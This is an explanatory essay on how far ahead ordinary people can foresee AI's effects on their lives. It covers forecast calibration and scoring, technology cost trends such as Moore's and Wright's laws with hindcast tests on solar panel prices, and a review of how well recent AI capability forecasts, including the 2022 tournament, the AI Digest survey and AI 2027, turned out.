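# How far ahead ordinary people can foresee changes brought by AI

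## What it means to foresee a change in one's life

Technology forecasting means estimating what machines will be able to do, what they will cost and how many people will use them. How far ahead a forecast looks is called its forecast horizon, and it varies with the forecast's purpose. *What can be forecast?*, part of a forecasting textbook, gives a horizon of a few minutes for routing telecommunications and several years for capital investment. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made such forecasts matter to private individuals too, because people choose an education, an occupation or a loan years before they learn how the choice turns out. A common view is that people can forecast the next few years of a technology but not its distant future. Some add that AI will change lives faster than anyone can prepare.

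A 19-year-old who works in an accounts office might have three decisions to make: whether to begin a four-year degree in accounting, whether to leave for a two-year course and retrain as an electrician, and whether to take out a 25-year mortgage on a flat with her partner. The course would end when she is 21, the degree when she is 23 and the loan when she is 44, but these dates are a poor guide to how far ahead she has to look. She has to look more than four years ahead to judge the degree, because its value lies mostly in what she earns afterwards. She may not need to look 25 years ahead to judge the mortgage, because she can pay the instalments from any job and sell the flat before the term ends.

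AI matters for all three decisions, but "what AI will do" covers three different things to forecast. The first is capability, for example whether any AI system will be able to prepare a small company's annual accounts from its receipts and bank statements by 2030. The second is diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention to everyday use, which here means the share of accounting firms that hand this work to such a system. The third is what happens to this particular person, meaning whether she has a job at 25 and what it pays.

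Even a confident forecast of AI capability can leave an accounting firm employee uncertain about her own future. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the relevant capability arrives by 2030. If it does, he gives a 50% chance that firms like hers adopt it, and if they do, a 30% chance that she loses her job as a result. Her chance of losing the job this way is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 13.5%. She might also lose it for reasons unrelated to AI, or she might be promoted because cheaper accounts bring the firm more clients.

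### What makes a forecast good

"AI could transform accounting" is not much of a forecast, because nothing that happens could prove it wrong. The same problem affects more careful statements. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. This describes the possibilities fairly, but together they cover nearly everything that might happen. People can weigh them against each other only if someone gives each a probability.

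A distributional forecast gives probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single figure. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue that planning requires such forecasts. They write that a single figure has limited value unless it is very accurate, and that when uncertainty is large it can be dangerous to people who take it too seriously. A borrower who hears that her income will grow by 3% a year may take the largest loan that this income supports. If she also hears that she has a one-in-ten chance of a year without work, she may well borrow less, although the central estimate is the same.

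Stated probabilities also let us check the forecaster. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% occur, and likewise for other probabilities. A single event tells us little about calibration. If an event given 70% doesn't happen, the forecaster may still be well calibrated, because about three in ten such events should fail to happen.

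Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is well calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. His forecasts lack sharpness. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) defines sharpness as how concentrated a forecast is, and describes the usual aim as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. For the 19-year-old, a national average for people with accounting degrees is like the daily "30%". It is probably sound as an average, but it gives her no information specific to her town or her office.

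The remaining test is whether a forecaster does better than a simple baseline rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". *Some simple forecasting methods*, from the same textbook, treats a more elaborate method as not worth considering unless it improves on such rules. Without this comparison, a forecaster can seem skilled just because the question was easy. A man who predicts every January that his neighbours will keep their jobs until December will be right about most of them, but so will anyone who assumes no change.

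A numerical score puts probability and baseline together. The version in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the guide to scoring on a website that collects forecasts, starts from pure chance, which for a yes-or-no question means 50%. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that came about, the score works out as

100 × (1 + log₂ p).

An answer of 50% scores zero whether or not the event occurs. An answer of 80% gains 68 points if the event occurs and loses 132 if it does not. Suppose the true chance is 80%. A forecaster who answers 80% will gain 28 points on average, while one who answers 99% will lose 34 on average, because each miss loses 564 points. The rule rewards people for stating what they believe and severely penalizes false certainty. Metaculus also warns that scores on individual questions are not very informative, since a reckless answer of 99% scores higher than 80%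 whenever the event occurs.

"Unpredictable" can mean that no outcome is certain or, more strongly, that every outcome is equally likely. The total of two dice is unpredictable only in the first sense. Of the 36 equally likely ways they can fall, six make seven and only one makes two, so seven is six times as likely as two. A player's best guess is therefore seven, though it will still be wrong five times out of six. The textbook places the time of tomorrow's sunrise at one end of a scale of predictability and tomorrow's lottery numbers at the other, and says that where everything else falls depends on factors such as how well we understand the causes and how much data we have. Most questions about a working life fall somewhere between. Calling one of them wholly unpredictable is a strong claim, because it means that no forecaster could do better on such questions than by giving every outcome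 the same probability.

### The argument and its rival

The common view about near and distant futures, once it is applied to a person's own life, rests on three premises:

1. Measures of technology follow steady trends for some years.
2. Errors accumulate, so distant forecasts say little.
3. What matters to a person follows from those measures, with enough notice.

If all three hold, the 19-year-old can foresee roughly how AI will affect her over the next few years, and she would gain little from looking much further ahead.

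Premise 1 concerns quantities such as the price of a component, the speed of a computer or an AI system's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a benchmark as including both the test data and the measures of performance, and as something researchers typically choose as a shared framework for comparing models.

The other measure that recurs in forecasts of AI is the task time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It is unrelated to the forecast horizon. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the measure describes the difficulty of the work, not how long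 an AI can run on its own.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI development, relies openly on premise 1. Its forecast for 2025 and 2026 draws heavily on straight-line extrapolation of past trends in computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores. It describes its forecast from 2027 onward as much less well grounded, partly because those years were further off, so it also contains premise 2.

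Forecasting further ahead is much harder if the effects of shocks last. Farmer and Lafond describe technology costs with a model in which each year's value, on a logarithmic scale, is the previous year's value plus a steady step and a random shock. Shocks in this model never fade. If a shortage raises a component's price this year, next year's improvement starts from the higher price, so the error in a ten-year forecast includes the shocks of all ten years. If costs instead returned to their old trend line after every disturbance, a forecaster who knew the line's slope could predict year 20 about as well as year two. Premise 2 depends on the world being more like Farmer and Lafond's model.

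Kokotajlo and his co-writers were also cautious for a reason separate from the accumulation of shocks. They expected AI to start speeding up AI research substantially, which would change the trend itself. A lasting change in the rate at which a quantity grows or falls is called a trend break, and even a forecaster who has measured past shocks carefully may have no warning of one. Some writers go further and expect a singularity, in the sense of a point after which events are unforeseeable to people living before it.

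Premise 2 also has a gap, because distant forecasts can be informative even if errors grow with distance. An error can grow every year for 25 years and still leave some outcomes far more likely than others, much as with the dice. How informative a forecast is also depends on the question. It may be impossible to predict the exact price of computing in 2051, but a borrower needs only a rough idea of whether she will be able to pay her instalments.

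Premise 3 applies the argument to a particular person, and it is easily left unstated. It claims that her circumstances follow from the technical measures, and that they follow late enough for her to do something about it. On the first claim, METR cautions that an eight-hour task time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, whereas an experienced employee knows the firm and its history. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also require dealing with other people and have standards of success that no program can score. An accounts office, for example, has clients who forget to send their invoices. So even with a perfect forecast of the task time horizon, she would need a second forecast to connect it with her job, and that connection can be tested against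 measured changes in jobs.

The rival claim is that change will arrive faster than individuals can anticipate it. It is an objection to the words "with enough notice", and it can be true even if premises 1 and 2 are both correct. Benchmark scores might rise smoothly for years, exactly as forecast, and the owner of the accounts office might still try a new product one spring and stop hiring trainees by the summer. This would surprise the trainees, though not an analyst of AI trends. The claim can also be false during very rapid progress, if people see the change coming early or can adapt to it easily.

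### Warning time and adjustment time

Deciding between the argument and its rival requires comparing two lengths of time. Warning time is the time between when a change can be reliably foreseen and when it arrives. Adjustment time is how long a person needs to prepare for the change or adapt to it. Change outpaces a person when the warning time is shorter than the adjustment time.

Suppose demand for junior bookkeepers will collapse in one bookkeeper's town in January 2030, and careful forecasters can first give this a high probability in July 2028. Her warning time is 18 months. If she enrols in a 24-month electrician's course on the day of the warning, she will still be six months from finishing when the work disappears. A four-year degree would leave her two and a half years short. But if selling her flat takes six months, she has ample time to get out of the mortgage. The same warning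 is too short for her to retrain but long enough for her to sell the flat, so the claim that AI is moving "too fast to prepare for" is hard to assess without knowing which preparation is meant.

What counts as foreseeing a change "reliably" also depends on what she would do about it. She can act without being certain, but the more she would give up by acting, the more probable the change should be. Taking a smaller loan is a small sacrifice and might be sensible at a 20% chance of losing her income. Giving up her wages for two years of study would require a higher probability, and every month she waits for stronger evidence leaves her less warning time.

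## Why technology trends can be extrapolated for a few years

The best-known technology trend is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would have a doubling time of two years, which means growing by about 40% a year. Researchers now use the name more loosely, for any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. In the records that Farmer and Lafond gathered, the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, that of solar panels by about 10% and that of aluminium by about 2%. Some costs have no downward trend. Coal, for example, cost about as much in 2015 as in 1890, after adjustment for inflation.

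Wright's law, which dates to T. P. Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, links cost to production instead of time. Under this law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. If the 1,000th unit costs $100 and each doubling saves 20%, the 2,000th will cost $80 and the 4,000th $64. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put the saving for solar panels at 23% per doubling.

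The two laws often lead to the same forecast. When cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate, it doubles at equal intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. In these data, the cumulative production of solar panels doubled about every 2.2 years, so a 23% fall in cost per doubling works out at about 11% a year. A forecaster can start with Moore's law, which requires no knowledge of production, and estimate how large its errors are likely to be.

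### How errors accumulate

The traditional method is to plot the logarithm of cost against time and fit a straight line. This assumes that a shock affects costs only in the year it occurs, after which they return to the line.

Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead. Their model is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where y(t) is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (negative if costs are falling) and n(t) is a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. In it, each year's cost also contains the shocks of all earlier years. Farmer and Lafond found that this model forecast more accurately on average than the fitted line, especially at short horizons.

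The model also gives the expected size of the forecast error. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, a measure of their typical size, and suppose the forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes. A forecast τ years ahead can then go wrong in two ways.

New shocks will arrive each year. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. After τ years they contribute τ × K² to the total variance, where K is the standard deviation of one year's shock.

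The forecaster will also have misjudged the trend, because the m changes that he averaged contained shocks of their own. The variance of his estimate is K²/m. He then applies the same mistaken rate in every year of the forecast, so after τ years the mistake is τ times as large and its variance τ² times as large. Together the two parts give

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

For solar panels K is about 0.15. With a trend estimated from five years of data, the variance one year ahead is 0.0225 × 1.2, or 0.027. The square root is 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, which means a typical error of about 18%. Ten years ahead, the term in brackets grows to 10 + 20, or 30, and the typical error becomes a factor of about 2.3, so a price forecast to be $1 could easily turn out to be $2.30 or 43 cents. About a third of forecasts would miss by more than the typical error. The table gives the factor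 for other horizons and for a forecaster with 33 years of data.

| Years ahead | Typical error, trend from 5 years | Typical error, trend from 33 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.18 | × 1.16 |
| 2 | × 1.29 | × 1.24 |
| 5 | × 1.6 | × 1.4 |
| 10 | × 2.3 | × 1.7 |
| 20 | × 4.5 | × 2.3 |

A longer price history barely improves a forecast of next year's price, but it greatly improves a forecast 20 years ahead, where most of the error comes from misjudging the trend. It cannot remove the error from new shocks, which would typically make a ten-year forecast wrong by a factor of 1.6 even for someone who knew the trend exactly.

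A household can be more confident that solar panels will get cheaper over the next decade than over the next year, although it can predict the eventual price less accurately. In the five-year example, panels have about a one-in-four chance of costing more a year from now than they do today, because a typical shock is larger than a year's progress. The chance falls to about one in nine over ten years.

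### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then, and comparing the forecast with what happened. They began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources, household appliances and foods, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they used six consecutive years of costs to forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this, moving the starting date forward a year each time, and produced 6,391 forecasts in total.

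Raw errors from such different technologies are hard to compare, since a 30% miss that is ordinary for DNA sequencing would be extraordinary for aluminium. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's noise and by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that forecast horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should follow one bell-shaped curve, whatever the technology or horizon.

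The observed forecast errors matched the predicted ones fairly closely, but only after a correction. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that are not independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another, and the shocks then add up instead of cancelling. They corrected for this with one additional number, the same for all technologies, chosen to match the observed errors. The match in overall size is therefore weak evidence for the model. The match in how errors grew with the horizon is better evidence, because a single number could not have fitted 20 horizons if the errors had grown differently. For the solar example, the correction raises the typical ten-year error from a factor of 2.3 to about 3.

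Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to be too optimistic, with costs falling slightly more slowly than predicted. There is less evidence at this range, because few of the records are long enough to test them.

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. Across the 53 technologies, the noise K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement (measured in logarithms), and this formula accounted for 87% of the variation in noise between technologies. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

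The link between improvement rate and noise greatly shortens how far ahead forecasts are useful for fast-moving technologies. At an improvement rate of 0.10, about that of solar panels, the line gives a noise of roughly 0.10. With five years of data, a forecaster's typical error would reach a factor of two after about 14 years. At a rate of 0.50, about that of transistors, the line gives a noise of 0.40, and the error would reach a factor of two after only about two years. These figures are averages, and solar panels are noisier than the line implies while transistors are steadier.

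### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond also used 33 years of changes in solar panel prices to forecast prices up to 2030. They expected the price to keep falling by roughly 10% a year from its 2013 level of $0.82 per watt of capacity, and gave a chance of about 5% that panels in 2030 would cost at least as much as in 2013.

For 2024, their corrected formula gives a central value of about $0.27, or roughly $0.36 after inflation, and a 95% range from about $0.08 to $1.70 in 2024 dollars. The world price of panels in December 2024 was $0.09 according to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. TaiyangNews' *Solar PV Industry Sets 703 GW Shipment Record in 2024* gives $0.08. The actual price was therefore about a quarter of the central forecast and at the very bottom of the range, so only someone who had planned for the whole range would have been just about covered.

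How accurate the forecast was depends partly on where the panels were sold. NREL gives an average American price of $0.29 in the third quarter of 2024, which is close to the central forecast but nearly three times the world price. There is also no single continuous price record to check the forecast against. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) uses Farmer and Lafond's figures for 2004 to 2009 and benchmark prices for panels sold in Europe from 2010.

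A glut of panels caused part of the surprise. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report of the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), describes Chinese manufacturers with too much capacity selling panels close to or below what they cost to make. By the end of 2025 prices had little room left to fall, and in the first quarter of 2026 they rose by 5% to 14%. Farmer and Lafond's model describes shocks well on average, but some shocks are temporary. If the glut passes, prices may rise part of the way back, and a forecast that treats the low price of 2024 as permanent would then be too low.

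Progress may also have sped up. TaiyangNews reports that solar module prices have fallen 25.8% with each doubling of cumulative shipments since 1976, but 40.7% since 2006. A 33-year average would have understated the more recent rate.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts for several energy technologies, made from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. Forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws came closer to those costs than experts' judgements did, and their ranges contained the costs more often. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Every method underestimated progress for almost every technology, whereas Farmer and Lafond found the opposite error at long horizons, so neither result supports always adjusting forecasts up or down.

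### Time or production as the guide

If costs fall because manufacturers learn from experience, Wright's law should forecast them better than Moore's. In 2017, Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws by repeating the hindcasting test on the 51 of the 53 technologies that had usable production data. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have.

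Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, and Moore's law, which predicts it from the date, give similar forecasts because cumulative production grows smoothly. If a factory's output drops by a third for one year, the total it has ever made still grows, only a little more slowly. In most of the industries studied, the total grew almost exponentially, so knowing it added little to knowing the date. For solar panels, the two laws implied yearly changes in the logarithm of cost of −0.1209 and −0.1213. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had earlier compared six such laws on 62 technologies and also found that Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's close behind.

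The laws lead to different forecasts when production departs from its trend. If sales of a product stall, its cost keeps falling under Moore's law but levels off under Wright's. To use Wright's law, a forecaster must first predict sales, which is hard. People often do this with an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves.

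How much production lowers costs is also uncertain, because lower prices attract buyers and so raise production. Wartime offers a partial test, since cost did not have its usual effect on production. RethinkX, a think tank that studies technological disruption, describes an analysis of wartime data that attributed about half of the fall in costs to cumulative production and the rest to unspecified factors that changed over time. Both laws therefore seem to describe part of what happens.

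### Which technologies the evidence covers

Farmer and Lafond chose their 66 technologies mainly by the availability of data, and most of the records came from earlier studies of falling costs. Technologies that failed early are probably underrepresented, because they do not leave 20 years of price data. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably has a "strong sample bias".

Farmer and Lafond then added to the problem by dropping 13 technologies that had not improved significantly, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They judged each technology on its complete record, but a forecaster halfway through that record could not have known whether the improvement would prove significant. They repeated their analysis many times with a random half of the remaining 53 technologies removed, and the pattern of errors hardly changed. This shows that no handful of technologies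 produced the result, but it cannot correct for failures that never entered the sample.

The finding therefore applies to technologies that have already improved for some years and are still in production. Newer ones are harder to forecast. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, projected the cost of machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Their projections varied widely depending on whether they assumed that manufacturers in different regions, or of different designs, learn from each other's production. All the assumptions were plausible.

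Another objection is that no common mechanism drives these trends. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, argues that Moore's law rested on physics, because smaller transistors worked better and cost less, whereas the falling cost of solar panels has little to do with the physics of the panel. This is a good reason not to explain one trend by analogy with the other. It weakens the forecasts less, because the hindcasting test required only that trends persist, whatever their causes. But a forecaster who does not know why a cost is falling is unlikely to foresee when it will stop.

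A technology's cost is also an imperfect measure of its usefulness. The world price of solar panels fell by 22% in 2024, according to NREL, but Dardour and colleagues put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at $43 per megawatt-hour in both 2023 and 2024. In the countries they examined in 2025, panels and inverters (which convert the panels' output for the grid) made up only about 35% of the cost of building a plant. Building costs fell by 6% that year, but the cost of the electricity rose by 1%, mainly because borrowing became more expensive in China. An accurate forecast of panel prices would not have accurately predicted electricity costs. Nearly all of the 53 records concern costs or prices and none concerns AI, so they don't provide direct evidence about benchmark scores, and AI forecasts need to be tested separately.

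### Trend breaks

Trends sometimes change permanently. The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several such breaks in their own data, and their model has no term for them. They reply that their hindcasting test included the breaks, so the published distribution of errors already includes forecasts that went wrong because a trend later changed. They conclude that breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless.

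Farmer and Lafond also found that errors shrank when they lengthened the history behind their forecasts from 4 years to 16. The errors shrank about as much as they should if the trends were constant. If trends changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

The reply is convincing for the average technology in the sample but weaker as a general claim, because how the technologies were selected also affects how many breaks were counted. A product whose costs stopped falling early and then rose would probably have failed the test for significant improvement, so the worst breaks are the most likely to be missing. The error distribution also reflects only the kinds of break that happened before the records ended.

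Over a few years, however, even an unforeseen break in a trend may add little error to a forecast. Suppose solar panels have been getting cheaper by 10% a year and the rate suddenly halves. A forecast that extends the old trend will be about 5% too low after one year, compared with a typical one-year error of 18%. After three years it will be about 14% too low, still less than half the typical error for that horizon. After ten years the actual price will be about 65% above the forecast. The error grows faster for technologies whose costs fall faster. If the rate halved for transistors, the actual cost would be 28% above the forecast after one year and more than double it after three.

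## How well recent AI progress was forecast

Researchers can test AI forecasts as they test forecasts of solar panel prices, by comparing old predictions with later results. The record for AI is much shorter, and most of it covers forecasts made one to three years ahead, the range in which premise 1 should hold best.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and some related technologies in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 89 participants as experts and 80 as superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The participants read each other's arguments, revised their forecasts and finished on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

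By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on each of four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
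| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The Olympiad is the leading international mathematics contest for school pupils. Under the Metaculus scoring rule described earlier, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% would lose 444 points and the experts' forecast of 8.6% would lose 254.

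Even a good forecaster will occasionally see an event happen after giving it 7%, but the superforecasters had four such surprises at once. The four outcomes were related, because better language models raised performance on all of them. The results therefore point to one large mistake about how fast these models would improve, rather than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would occur.

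General pessimism about technology can't explain the forecasters' errors on AI, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were also at least 30 times too high.

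Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is comparable to ranking in the bottom 3% of a group. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. These medians may have done slightly better than "no change", but they did not beat "the trend continues".

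The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" would have been very inaccurate for MATH scores, so this overall result is only weak evidence about forecasts of AI.

Participants' accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. So far, a good short-term record gives little reason to prefer one person's view of the distant future to another's.

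### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI developments, asked for forecasts only one year ahead. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where several measures of AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published an analysis of the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
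|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
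| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the median forecast was much closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change would have been. On the fifth, SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 9 points too low.

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where scores rose by 47 points and the median respondent expected a rise of 27. Epoch AI read the explanations a few dozen respondents gave and suggests that some people did not extrapolate the existing trend, while others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

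Respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. The three companies' revenue was almost twice the median forecast, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion a year. By the end of 2024, they were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have led to about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, by a factor of about 4.8.

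Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The share of Americans who named it as the country's main problem hardly changed, and the median forecast's error was almost eight times as large as that of a forecast of no change.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. A question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

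### Why one year was easier than three

AI progress clearly surprised the tournament's participants more than the survey's respondents. The two are hard to compare exactly, since the tournament recorded probabilities and the survey is best known for its medians.

Part of the error comes from how far ahead the forecasts looked. In Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, when a forecaster has five years of data, the typical error is twice as large for a forecast three years ahead as for one a year ahead.

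Survey respondents also had a more recent trend to extend. Between the tournament and the Olympiad result, AI companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Participants in 2022 had to foresee this change or something equivalent, but it had already happened by the time of the survey. When OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. This was more than half of the total rise to 40.7%, so anyone who answered after seeing it only had to predict the rest.

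Benchmarks also limit how large an error can be, because no percentage score can exceed 100%. A forecast of 80% can be at most 20 points too low. Revenue has no such ceiling, and respondents underestimated it by the largest proportion.

Self-selection might also explain some of the survey's success, because people who always predict rapid change will look skilled in a year of rapid change. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and its respondents expected fast progress. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% thought this would happen by 2040.

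Epoch AI's comparison within the group gives some evidence against the idea that enthusiasm alone produced the good forecasts. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by then. But the comparison includes few real sceptics, so it can't show how a less interested group would have done. The public's poor result in the tournament suggests that knowing the subject helps, even if enthusiasm does not. The shorter horizon and the more recent trend are better-supported explanations for the good forecasts.

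### Scenarios and yearly predictions

Some forecasters write a story of the coming years instead of answering set questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described a world in which companies spend heavily on ever larger models and many people talk to chatbots. He was less accurate about the order of events. In his story, AI first plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero system ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

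Stories are hard to score because readers can easily remember the details that came true and forget the rest. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contained enough numbers for a more systematic check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the progress it had predicted on each measure with actual progress. It found that progress overall had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

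The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The supply of computing power grew mostly on schedule. Most of the qualitative predictions also came true, including that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice. The writers had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later estimated the lead at two months or less.

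The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the writers averaged by category to keep these from dominating. A simple average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The result for the task time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task an AI can complete, depends on which version of the forecast is used. The time horizon grew at 66% of the pace in the graph the writers originally shared, but that graph contained an error. It grew at 104% of the pace in a central version of the forecast they had meant to show.

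A second grading in mid-2026 put the overall pace of progress at roughly 70% to 90% of that in *AI 2027*. By November some readers thought that progress had overtaken the scenario. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

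The forecasters behind the scenario kept changing their dates. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks their estimates of when AI would do any coding task as well as the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and more cheaply. By January 2026, Kokotajlo had pushed his median back to late 2029, and his co-writer Eli Lifland had pushed his to early 2032. In April, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, largely because the task time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed.

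In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who had come third in the AI Digest survey, made ten predictions for 2026. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

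AI had clearly achieved two of the easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems had perfect scores. It had probably achieved a third, making a simple story game as good as the worst ones people buy. It was unclear whether AI could organize a child's birthday party, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. Cotra thought AI had passed one of the harder tasks "in spirit", producing work worthy of a top mathematics journal, though she doubted that it could write the paper well enough. AI was still far from achieving another, organizing a wedding for 100 guests.

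Cotra's stated chances imply that AI would succeed at four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August, with more than four months left, it was already close to that, with about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones done. Her impression was that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while video and logistics were roughly on schedule. Ten questions are too few to judge her calibration, and she notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

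The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions graded by 2026, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026), a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

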